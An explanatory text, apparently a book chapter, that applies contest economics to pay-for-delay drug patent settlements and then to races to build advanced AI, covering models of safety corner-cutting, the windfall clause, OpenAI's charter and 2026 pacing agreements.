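| Outcome | Patent holder | Generic maker | Customers' savings | Legal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
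| Trial, on average | 315 | 40 | 125 | 20 |
| Generic enters after two and a half years, no payment | 325 | 50 | 125 | 0 |
| Generic waits five years for a payment of 100 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Both companies will accept any payment between 40 and 185 for the full delay. Of the 145 between those limits, only 20 is effort saved by avoiding a trial, and the other 125 is what customers would have saved on average after one. In the patent race, the bargaining range equaled the waste the rivals avoided. Here most of it comes from customers, so the companies can have a strong reason to settle even if the trial would cost them almost nothing.

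A settlement that only fixes an entry date does not have this effect. The patent holder wants a later date and the generic maker an earlier one, so they bargain towards a date that reflects the strength of the patent. In the example, they would agree on entry after 2.4 to 3 years.

The Supreme Court considered a real settlement of this kind in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay Pharmaceuticals sold AndroGel, a testosterone gel, and several generic makers had challenged its patent. In 2006 Actavis agreed to keep its generic version off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, and two other companies a total of $72 million. The companies said the money was for services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, said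 the services were worth little and the payments were for delay.

A lower court had dismissed the case because the settlement restricted the generic makers no more than the patent itself could. The Supreme Court let it proceed by five votes to three. Justice Breyer's opinion said that a large, unexplained payment suggests that the patent holder doubts its patent will survive and is sharing its monopoly profits to avoid a court ruling on it. Chief Justice Roberts argued in dissent that a patent already entitles its holder to keep competitors out, so a settlement within its terms takes nothing from customers. His argument is strongest for a patent that is certainly valid. When validity is in doubt, customers lose the chance that a court would have struck the patent down, which is worth 125 in the example.

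The Court rejected the FTC's proposal to presume such payments illegal. Judges must instead weigh a deal's harm to competition against any justification for it, a test called the "rule of reason". A payment may be lawful if it covers only the legal costs saved by settling or pays a fair price for real services.

FTC staff estimated in the 2010 report *Pay-for-Delay* that these deals cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year. Settlements with payments kept generics off the market nearly 17 months longer on average than those without. The two groups of settlements covered different drugs, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the patents. The annual figure also assumes that companies would keep making such deals at the same rate, but the FTC's count of potential pay-for-delay settlements fell from 40 in fiscal year 2012 to 14 in fiscal year 2015. In 2015 Teva, which had bought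 the maker of the sleep drug Provigil, agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a case over payments to four generic makers.

The rule of reason still leaves room for disagreement about each deal. The first such case to reach a jury after *Actavis* concerned the heartburn drug Nexium. In 2014 the jurors found that the payment was large and unjustified, but the companies won because the jurors also found that the generic would not have arrived earlier without it. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that a patent holder's promise not to sell its own generic during the challenger's 180 days can count as a payment. In 2021 another appeals court ruled for the FTC against the generic maker Impax without requiring proof that the patent was weak. Congress has repeatedly considered bills to presume these deals illegal, but none had become law by 2025. European law is stricter, and since 2020 the European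 Court of Justice has treated a payment as an inherent restriction of competition if its only plausible explanation is that both companies preferred not to compete.

Defenders of the payments argue that a generic maker has more reason to challenge a patent if it can expect a good settlement. The same effect draws newcomers into the patent race. But customers gain from a challenge only if it brings a generic to market sooner, which does not happen when the challenger takes the money and waits until the patent expires.

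### When ending a contest helps outsiders

An agreement can help or hurt the public, depending on whether the rivals' effort would have harmed or benefited other people. In the drug example, a trial would have used up 20 and saved customers 125. When two armies fight over a province, the fighting harms civilians, so a settlement helps them as well as the two sides.

Agreements to stop lobbying fall in between. If two companies share an exclusive import licence instead of lobbying against each other for it, they save resources, and customers pay the monopoly price either way. But the companies together now gain the full value of each licence instead of half, so they have more reason to seek others.

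Agreements over research can also help or hurt consumers. In *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios*, Moraga-González considers firms that divide their money between two projects that differ in profitability and social value. Competing firms tend to crowd into the more profitable project, partly to take business from each other. A merger moves some of that money to the other project. This helps consumers if firms capture a larger share of the more profitable project's social value than of the other's, and hurts consumers if firms capture a smaller share.

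The North Pacific Fur Seal Convention of 1911 compensated rivals for ending their competition, and it benefited others besides the parties. Sealers from several countries had been hunting at sea, where they failed to recover many of the seals they shot and left pups to starve on land by killing their mothers. The United States and Russia, which controlled the main breeding islands, agreed with Japan and with Britain, which acted for Canada, to end this hunting. In return, Japan and Canada each received 15 percent of the skins that the Americans and Russians took on land. The herds recovered. The members also closed their markets to skins taken at sea, which left newcomers with few places to sell them.

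## Races for advanced AI modelled as contests

In models of races to build advanced artificial intelligence, a rival hurrying to be first may cause a disaster that makes everyone lose the prize and harms people who never took part. Similarly, sealers who raced one another at sea were destroying the herds they all depended on.

The contestants are companies or states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at a wide range of intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass human abilities. The first company to succeed may win years of commercial leadership, and the first state may win military and political supremacy. Some strategists expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals permanently.

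Effort in such a race includes computer chips, electricity and researchers' time. It can also include sacrificing safety, because a developer that tests its systems less finishes sooner and is more likely to win, but has less protection against disaster. Each firm in the patent race spent only its own money, whereas an AI developer that skimps on safety can also destroy what its rivals have.

Not all the money laboratories spend on the race is wasted, because each also sells its AI model to customers. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models the race as an all-pay contest, which includes the cost of research. Several later models leave out that cost and include only the loss of safety.

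### Cutting corners to win

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), which appeared as an Oxford technical report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

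A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no disaster occurs, the winner's payoff exceeds the loser's by e. Teams could narrow this gap by becoming friendlier or by promising the loser part of the gains.

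Suppose no team knows how skilled it or anyone else is, only that each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/µ. Finishing first instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when

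se/µ = 1/n

s = µ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

When two teams compete with e = 1 and µ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, so the winner's AI causes a disaster half the time and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. Each firm in the two-firm patent race also expects a quarter of the prize, but the firms lose value through spending, while the teams lose it through reduced safety. If the teams instead tossed a coin to decide who would develop the AI, and the winner developed it carefully, each team's expected payoff would be 0.5.

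Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody's skill known | Each knows its own | All skills public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

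Halving the gap halves the effort of the two firms in the patent race, but it removes the danger entirely for the two uninformed teams. Each cut in safety does a team the same harm however careful it already is, so once the gap falls below e = µ/n, or one fifth for five teams, even the first cut isn't worthwhile.

Knowledge of the teams' skills makes the race more dangerous because a weak team learns that it needs to take risks. When all skills are public, the best team always wins, but it has to cut corners to keep the second-best team from overtaking it. The leader's safety level is its lead in skill divided by e, so the closest races are the riskiest. Adding teams increases the danger in every column of the table. The exception is when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own skill, since then only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against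 many others.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows it to be much worse, and models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

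For example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it first, but has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of two firms 300. Building it has an expected value of 70 − 90, or −20, so neither firm would do it alone. But if one firm expects the other to build it, it can expect −90 from staying out, because it still faces the catastrophe, and −55 from racing with an even chance of winning. Both firms therefore race, although each would get zero if neither did. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says that firms exposed to the catastrophe anyway may as well take part and hope to win.

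Cornes and Hartley's proof that rivals' total spending cannot exceed the prize relied on every player being able to spend nothing and lose nothing. A firm that stays out of an AI race can still suffer a loss. The two firms' contest payoffs are −55 each, or −110 in total. If they could build AGI safely together and share the prize of 100, the bargaining range would be 210 wide (100 + 55 + 55), more than twice the prize.

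Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on AGI risk reverses at the critical market size. In markets with few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because firms put some of them into safety. A firm may also gain by credibly committing to slower, safer work, since its rivals should then slow down too. Firms that dislike the race but cannot leave it also have a selfish reason to ask for industry-wide regulation.

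### When two states would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two self-interested states would both stop racing to superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins loses control of its AI 15 percent of the time, and one that pauses and wins never does. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, is the winner-loser gap. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of C, which may be larger than 1.

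In the paper's model of a moratorium, one state still wins when both pause, so "pause" means developing with maximum caution. The results therefore don't show that states would give up superintelligence altogether.

A state's decision depends on what its rival does. Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, s the safety level of a state that races, here 0.85, and σ the amount of uncertainty in the contest. With b = (1 − s)/σ, a state prefers to pause

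if the rival pauses, when C ≥ W × q × (1 − exp(−b)) / (1 − s) − 1

if the rival races, when C ≥ s × W × q × (exp(b) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

The condition is stricter when the rival races, because a state that pauses alone will probably lose. The table applies both formulas at W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Frontrunner's chance if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the frontrunner pauses | Both pause |
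|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 75% | C below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | – | above 3.9 |
| 90% | C below 1.0 | – | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

When two states are equally matched, pausing and racing are both stable outcomes over a wide range of costs. Each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races otherwise. When one state is far ahead, lack of trust is no longer the obstacle to a pause. The leader can be cautious because it is likely to win anyway, but the laggard takes advantage of that caution unless it fears a catastrophe enough.

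A smaller gap makes pausing easier. At W = 0.7, the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas some state always wins. A higher σ makes a lead or extra speed count for less, so it acts like lower decisiveness.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite statements by leading researchers, the international summits that began in 2023, and polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans wanted superintelligence held back until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence shows growing concern, but C in the model is the cost as governments perceive it, and nobody has measured whether any government puts it above 1.6.

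### Slowing down together

Roussel's states choose only once, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) choose at every moment how fast to increase their capability, from zero to a maximum speed of 1, and can respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the maximum. A disaster can strike only while at least one firm's capability exceeds the safety threshold, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

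The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves along the safety threshold. If the danger above the threshold is a constant hazard λ and firms discount future profit at rate r, the value of each course, as a multiple of one period's current profit, is

both pace forever: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

both race forever: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more than racing once λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). Below that level, no agreement to pace can last, because a firm can guarantee itself at least the racing value by racing. Racing remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α, since a firm that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up its lead. The table uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples.

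| Hazard (λ) | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | pacing |

Low risk therefore produces a race, and high risk produces restraint even without a regulator. In between, both firms prefer to pace but may race anyway. This middle range has width (1 − g)β, so it grows with the damage that a rival's progress does to a firm's profit. Faster safety research narrows the range and lowers both its limits.

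In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, pacing can require the leader to stop until its rival catches up, after which both move forward together. If safety research is already too far behind, the leader races on forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth while the danger continued.

Secrecy also weakens restraint. Suppose a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. At λ = 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's condition implies that pacing holds only if the delay between building and deploying them is shorter than about 0.61 of a period. With a longer delay, a firm could secretly build enough of a lead to raise its profit by more than 84 percent before its rival's response took effect. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' abilities makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once and cannot punish each other. When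 rivals can respond, visibility lets each hold back on condition that the other does.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a firm only its own future profits. They note that firms that cared about the wider losses would find pacing easier. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that the race can be halted only by making firms bear the cost of ruin, and derives how much legal liability would make waiting worthwhile.

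### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Rivals hurry because they want to win and because they bear only part of the danger they create. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two reasons in a model of three laboratories. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain.

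Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to put into capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A higher capability share shortens a lab's takeoff, though with diminishing returns. Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months, partly because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing.

A contest over arrival dates decides who gets the prize. If lab n finishes after T_n months, then

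chance of lab n = exp(−κT_n) / sum of exp(−κT) over all labs

This is Tullock's success function with exp(−T) in place of effort and κ as the decisiveness parameter. Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month, so a lab that finishes a year before two rivals that finish at the same time has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three finish together.

In Gan's model, each of three labs keeps a business worth B if it survives the takeoff. The winner also gets a prize Π, which Gan sets at 3B, for a total of 4B. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all three with nothing. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before dangerous capabilities arrive, so each month of delay can lower the total hazard. Gan defines a lab's hurdle as the smallest reduction in hazard for which it would accept the delay.

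For a racing lab, the hurdle comes from these steps:

- A month's delay postpones the lab's reward, which costs it 0.25 percent of its expected stake at Gan's discount rate.
- It also lowers the lab's chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. The prize is 3B and the lab expects 2B in all, so this costs 2.5 percent of its stake.
- The lab loses 2.75 percent altogether. But its own research causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so it accepts the delay only if the same delay by every lab would lower the total hazard by three times that much, 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

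A month's delay can be worthwhile with a much smaller reduction in hazard if all labs follow a common rule. When every lab slows equally, no lab's chance of winning changes, and the industry takes the whole hazard into account. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 percent. Without the contest, but with each lab still taking only a third of the hazard into account, the threshold would be 0.75 percent.

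| What drives the labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for research | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and partly counted hazard (racing) | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest, with each lab counting all the hazard it causes | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Partly counted hazard, no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (one rule for all labs) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

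Racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 6 to 75 percent, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest from the race lowers the chance to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If labs instead start by counting all the hazard they cause, the chance falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that lowers it to 6 percent, which closes only 39 percent of the gap.

The two figures differ because the effects of the two causes multiply. When a lab counts only a third of the hazard, everything it gains from speed triples, including its better odds of winning. Either remedy stops this tripling of the contest's reward, so the reduction is attributed to whichever remedy is applied first. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders, but it has no single true value. Removing either cause would slow the labs greatly, and removing the contest would slow them more.

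Research and the chance of catastrophe both rise sharply with the contest's decisiveness, κ. If κ is half as large, the labs put 8 percent of their compute into research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. If κ is twice as large, they put everything except the safety share into research, and the chance rises to 81 percent. Research also rises with the number of labs. Two labs would put 11 percent of their compute into it, and four would put in the maximum of 95 percent.

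A lab that slows down alone achieves little. If it adopts the 0.06 percent share that a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will follow. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize compared with B, and at the values he chose they don't respond at all.

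### Publishing every finding

Gan finds a second way to reach the coordinated pace, one that requires no limit on research. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all labs work from one shared frontier and finish together, so none can improve its odds by hurrying. Each lab's research also moves the shared frontier, which changes the hazard and the arrival date for everyone in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs the two as the industry would, and the hurdle falls to 0.25 percent.

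In Armstrong's race, the public knowledge that increases the danger lets teams learn who is ahead, but not use one another's skill. In Gan's version, publication gives rivals the findings themselves, and nobody is ahead.

Gan treats complete and immediate publication as an ideal. A delay gives the publishing lab a head start, and a lab can gain by keeping some research to itself. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who can also read the findings. It also leaves out the risk that publication could put dangerous capabilities in the hands of people outside the three labs.

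### What the numbers rest on

The 18 months and the 75 percent in the racing row are calibration targets, not predictions. Gan took them, with other targets, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgements. He also assumed that racing labs would put half their compute into research, and fitted κ to match. The other three rows are the model's own results and show how labs in this scenario would behave under different incentives.

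Gan's other forces explain a hurdle of only 0.75 percent, but the assumed racing speed requires 8.3 percent, so the contest is fitted to supply the rest. The contest's share would therefore include the effect of any reason to race that is outside the model, such as optimism about safety or pressure from investors.

The answer depends on the assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap and removing it second closes 20 percent, for an average of 44 percent. If that chance is below about 11.8 percent, or if the takeoff would take less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed speed. With κ fixed at 0.075, labs race at maximum speed when the takeoff would take 9 or 12 months.

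The very slow pace of the common rule depends on Gan's assumption that delay makes AI safer, because knowledge from safety research accumulates steadily and lowers every later danger. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure to danger, and the labs wouldn't do it, with or without a common rule. The 69-month takeoff maximises the labs' joint payoff, which excludes the benefits to other people of getting AI earlier. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. He considers these results illustrative, not estimates for any real lab.

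### Does the first to arrive take everything?

All these models predict that competitors race harder when winning is worth much more than losing. Recent leads in AI have been short. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model capability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the typical leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, by 161 points to 160. The top score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a one-point lead equals little more than three weeks of progress.

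Followers are not far behind the leaders. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The lead has passed quickly from one model to another, but every model at the frontier in that period was American.

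With Gan's κ, a lab that finishes seven weeks before two tied rivals wins 36 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three tie. A lab that finishes four months ahead wins 40 percent of the time. A follower only a few months behind should also limit what the leader can charge, so the commercial race looks far from winner-take-all.

The index covers only released models, and a lab may have a stronger one that it hasn't released. The seven-week figure is for individual models, so a lab that replaces its own leading model stays ahead for longer. Test scores also don't measure the money or military power a lead brings.

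Labs may race just as hard when leads are short. Deng, Fu and colleagues showed that when a lead is easy to lose, rivals together spend almost the full value of the prize, because the trailing side never gives up. In Armstrong's model, if every team's skill is public, the leader takes the most risk when the runner-up is close. If the final prize is large and lasting, frequent changes of leader are a reason to expect intense competition until someone wins it.

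The argument that the prize would last depends on AI doing AI research. If better models speed up research, a lab that is slightly ahead may pull further ahead. Gan's equations model one version of this, in which research runs ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start for the same compute, and the second half of the progress takes about 3 of the 18 months. The table shows how far behind a lab would be if it followed the same path some time later, as a percentage of the total progress.

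| How much later the follower starts | Gap when the follower starts | Gap when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 2% | 35% |
| 4 months | 6% | 59% |
| 7 months | 12% | 75% |

A four-month lead that hardly matters at the start thus becomes more than half the distance by the end. But the follower still finishes four months later, as it would have without the acceleration. For the lead to last, the winner must use those four months to do something its rivals cannot undo, such as disabling their projects or taking control of the chips they need. The lead could also grow in months if the leader's better models earned it more money to spend on compute, but the labs in Gan's model all have the same compute.

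Past leads show no sign of such growth. According to Epoch AI, the frontier advanced by about 8 points a year before April 2024, a period in which GPT-4 led for a year. It advanced nearly twice as fast afterwards, and leads lasted only weeks. But people did most of the research in those years, so this is weak evidence about a period in which AI does it. The tenfold acceleration in Gan's model is also an assumption. A decisive strategic advantage is therefore possible but unproven, and it depends mainly on what a developer could do with a lead of a few months.

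Labs and governments have to decide how hard to race before they know what the winner will get, so they act on what they believe. A race among rivals who all expect a decisive advantage can therefore be as dangerous as one in which the advantage is real. An agreement to slow down is easier to sustain while leads last only weeks or months, because a rival that breaks it can expect the others to catch up and retaliate, which they could no longer do if a lead became permanent.

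## Proposals to share the gains of advanced AI in advance

An agreement to slow down leaves the whole prize to whoever finishes first, so each rival still has a reason to break it. Under other proposals, AI developers would promise, before anyone has won, that the winner will share its gains or that a developer who falls behind will stop competing and help the leader. In the two-firm patent race, a promise to share saves effort only if both firms believe it, and it saves more the more it narrows the gap between what the winner and the loser receive.

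### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at the University of Oxford, is the most detailed proposal. It suggests that AI firms sign a legal commitment to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The firms would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits, when the expected cost is low because each firm will probably never have to pay. A firm that already expected to win would have much more to lose by signing.

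What a firm owes depends on its annual profit as a share of the whole world's output. The rates work like income tax brackets:

| Part of the firm's profit, as a share of world output | Portion of that part the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, or 9.8 percent of its profit. A firm with a 1 percent chance of reaching that profit and then paying the same sum every year faces an expected cost today of about $649 million. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave $414 million in that year alone.

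American courts usually let managers decide on gifts, and they judge those decisions by what the managers could expect at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore think the clause would be lawful. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay when the company was small and later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

They wanted the money mainly to help people who lose their jobs to machines and to limit inequality, and also hoped that spreading it across borders would ease international competition over AI. The table shows how the clause changes the two-firm race when the winner's profit is the prize of 100.

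| Winner's annual profit, as a share of world output | Share of profit donated | Each firm's effort if both sign | Chance of winning for a firm that signs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.8% | 24.8 | 49.8% |
| 1.87% (the $5 trillion example) | 9.8% | 22.6 | 47.4% |
| 10% | 18.1% | 20.5 | 45.0% |
| 50% | 43.6% | 14.1 | 36.1% |

The clause cuts effort substantially only if the winner's profits reach an enormous share of the world economy. A firm that signs alone has less to win than its rival, so it spends less and wins less often. For this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues list keeping signers competitive with non-signers among the clause's design goals.

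Who receives the money matters as much as the rate. A donation of 9.8 percent to the public narrows the gap between winner and loser from 100 to 90.2. Paying the same sum to the losing firm would narrow it to 80.5, because the loser would also gain. Each firm would then spend 20.1 and expect a payoff of 29.9, compared with an expected payoff of 22.6 under the donation and 25 with no promise.

Having the winner of an AI race donate part of its gains to the public may not make the race any safer. In Armstrong's model, a team cuts corners on safety until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the added risk of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. A donation shrinks the winner's reward and the loss from a disaster in the same proportion, so two uninformed teams that care only about their own income still choose a safety level of 50 percent, however much the winner gives away. If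 the winner pays the losing team instead, both become more careful, and the danger disappears once the loser gets a third of the total.

*Democratising AI* (2023) lists the clause among several ways to spread AI profits and calls it a middle course, since taxes may not reach far enough if a few laboratories earn monopoly profits. One aim of such schemes is to keep the gap between nations that lead in AI and nations that lag from widening. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but they argue for the clause because it needs the consent of individual firms instead of a political majority, and because a firm can send money abroad more easily than a national treasury can.

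### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI made a different promise in its 2018 charter. It worried that a late race to AGI would leave too little time for safety, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

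The charter gives the loser no share of the winner's gains. But OpenAI also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. In Armstrong's terms, a team that counts a rival's success as its own has an enmity of zero, and so no reason to cut corners. Investors and staff may feel differently about a rival's victory. In the patent race, a firm that stopped after both had spent their 25 would give up an even chance of winning 100 and recover nothing.

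The promise also takes effect late. Two years before AGI, developers will already have paid for most of their data centres and research, so stopping then would save little money. But those last two years may be the most dangerous, which is a good argument for the promise.

OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a rival was close enough, safe enough and like-minded enough. The leading model changes about every seven weeks, so several developers, including OpenAI, might meet the two-year condition at once. A rival might also exaggerate its progress, hoping OpenAI would withdraw.

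OpenAI published a new set of principles in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects that the company will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is a much weaker commitment than ceasing to compete. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noted that the new document does not mention stepping aside. In a June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. The charter, which contains the old promise to step aside, was still on the company's website later that month.

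OpenAI's earlier post *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the promise alongside a cap on investors' returns, which was meant to keep the company from chasing unlimited value at the risk of a catastrophe. Such a cap reduces the prize for winning. OpenAI dropped its cap in 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares.

### Joint projects and payments between states

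States could remove the gap by building the most powerful systems in one shared laboratory and owning the result together. European countries already share CERN, a particle physics laboratory, but a member of CERN loses little if someone else finds a particle first. A closer precedent is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for an international authority that would own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. Each wanted the other to take the first risk, and the plan failed.

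The value of a joint AI project depends on how much safer it is than a race. In the earlier example of two firms, AGI is worth 100, and a catastrophe costs each firm 300. If the firms share a laboratory that carries the same 30 percent risk as the race, they expect to lose 110 between them, the same as if they raced. At a 10 percent risk, they expect to gain 30. The project is better than building nothing only if the risk is below one in seven. Pooling therefore has to make development much safer, and the money it saves on duplicated research is a minor benefit.

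The partners must also agree on shares. A state three times as strong as its partner will refuse equal ownership, because it expects 56.25 from a race. Sharing research would make the two states equally strong, so if the project broke up, each would expect 25 from a renewed race. The leader therefore risks losing more than half of its contest payoff, and a larger share of the project is worth little to it if its partner can leave with the knowledge.

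Leaving out a serious rival causes another problem, because the outsider gains most when the others merge. If four of five equally strong laboratories merged, each member's payoff would rise from 4 to 6.25 and the outsider's from 4 to 25. A project among democracies alone could still benefit its members, especially if pooling made them much better at research. Without that improvement, it would give China's developers an easier race.

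A leading state could also share the benefits without sharing a laboratory, by promising other states access to its systems or part of the income in return for restraint. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, and in return gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a pledge by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew and built nuclear weapons.

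A state a third as strong as the leader would accept as little as 6.25 to stay out of the race, and the leader could offer up to 43.75. A deal would be harder to reach than these figures suggest, because a laggard that is catching up will ask for a share based on the strength it expects to have later, and inspectors cannot count AI systems as they count reactors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar comparison with planes and missiles, which are much easier to count than AI systems, whose abilities even their developers measure badly.

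### Agreements about pace and safety alone

The pledges and talks of 2026 do not divide the gains. The most prominent is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published in September. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, describes its three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each company, with access like that of an employee, and report on its safety practices. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its competitors.
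2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common limits. A model that reached a certain level of hacking skill, for instance, would have to pass set safety tests before its developer could train it further or release it. The companies might also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI.
3. Other governments join, with international inspections.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations within hours. A 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is also about speed. In the White House Accord of September 2026, technology companies accepted voluntary safety controls.

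The United States and China also agreed that month to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, which could not agree on a name for the talks. Washington uses "super intelligence" for what Beijing calls AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

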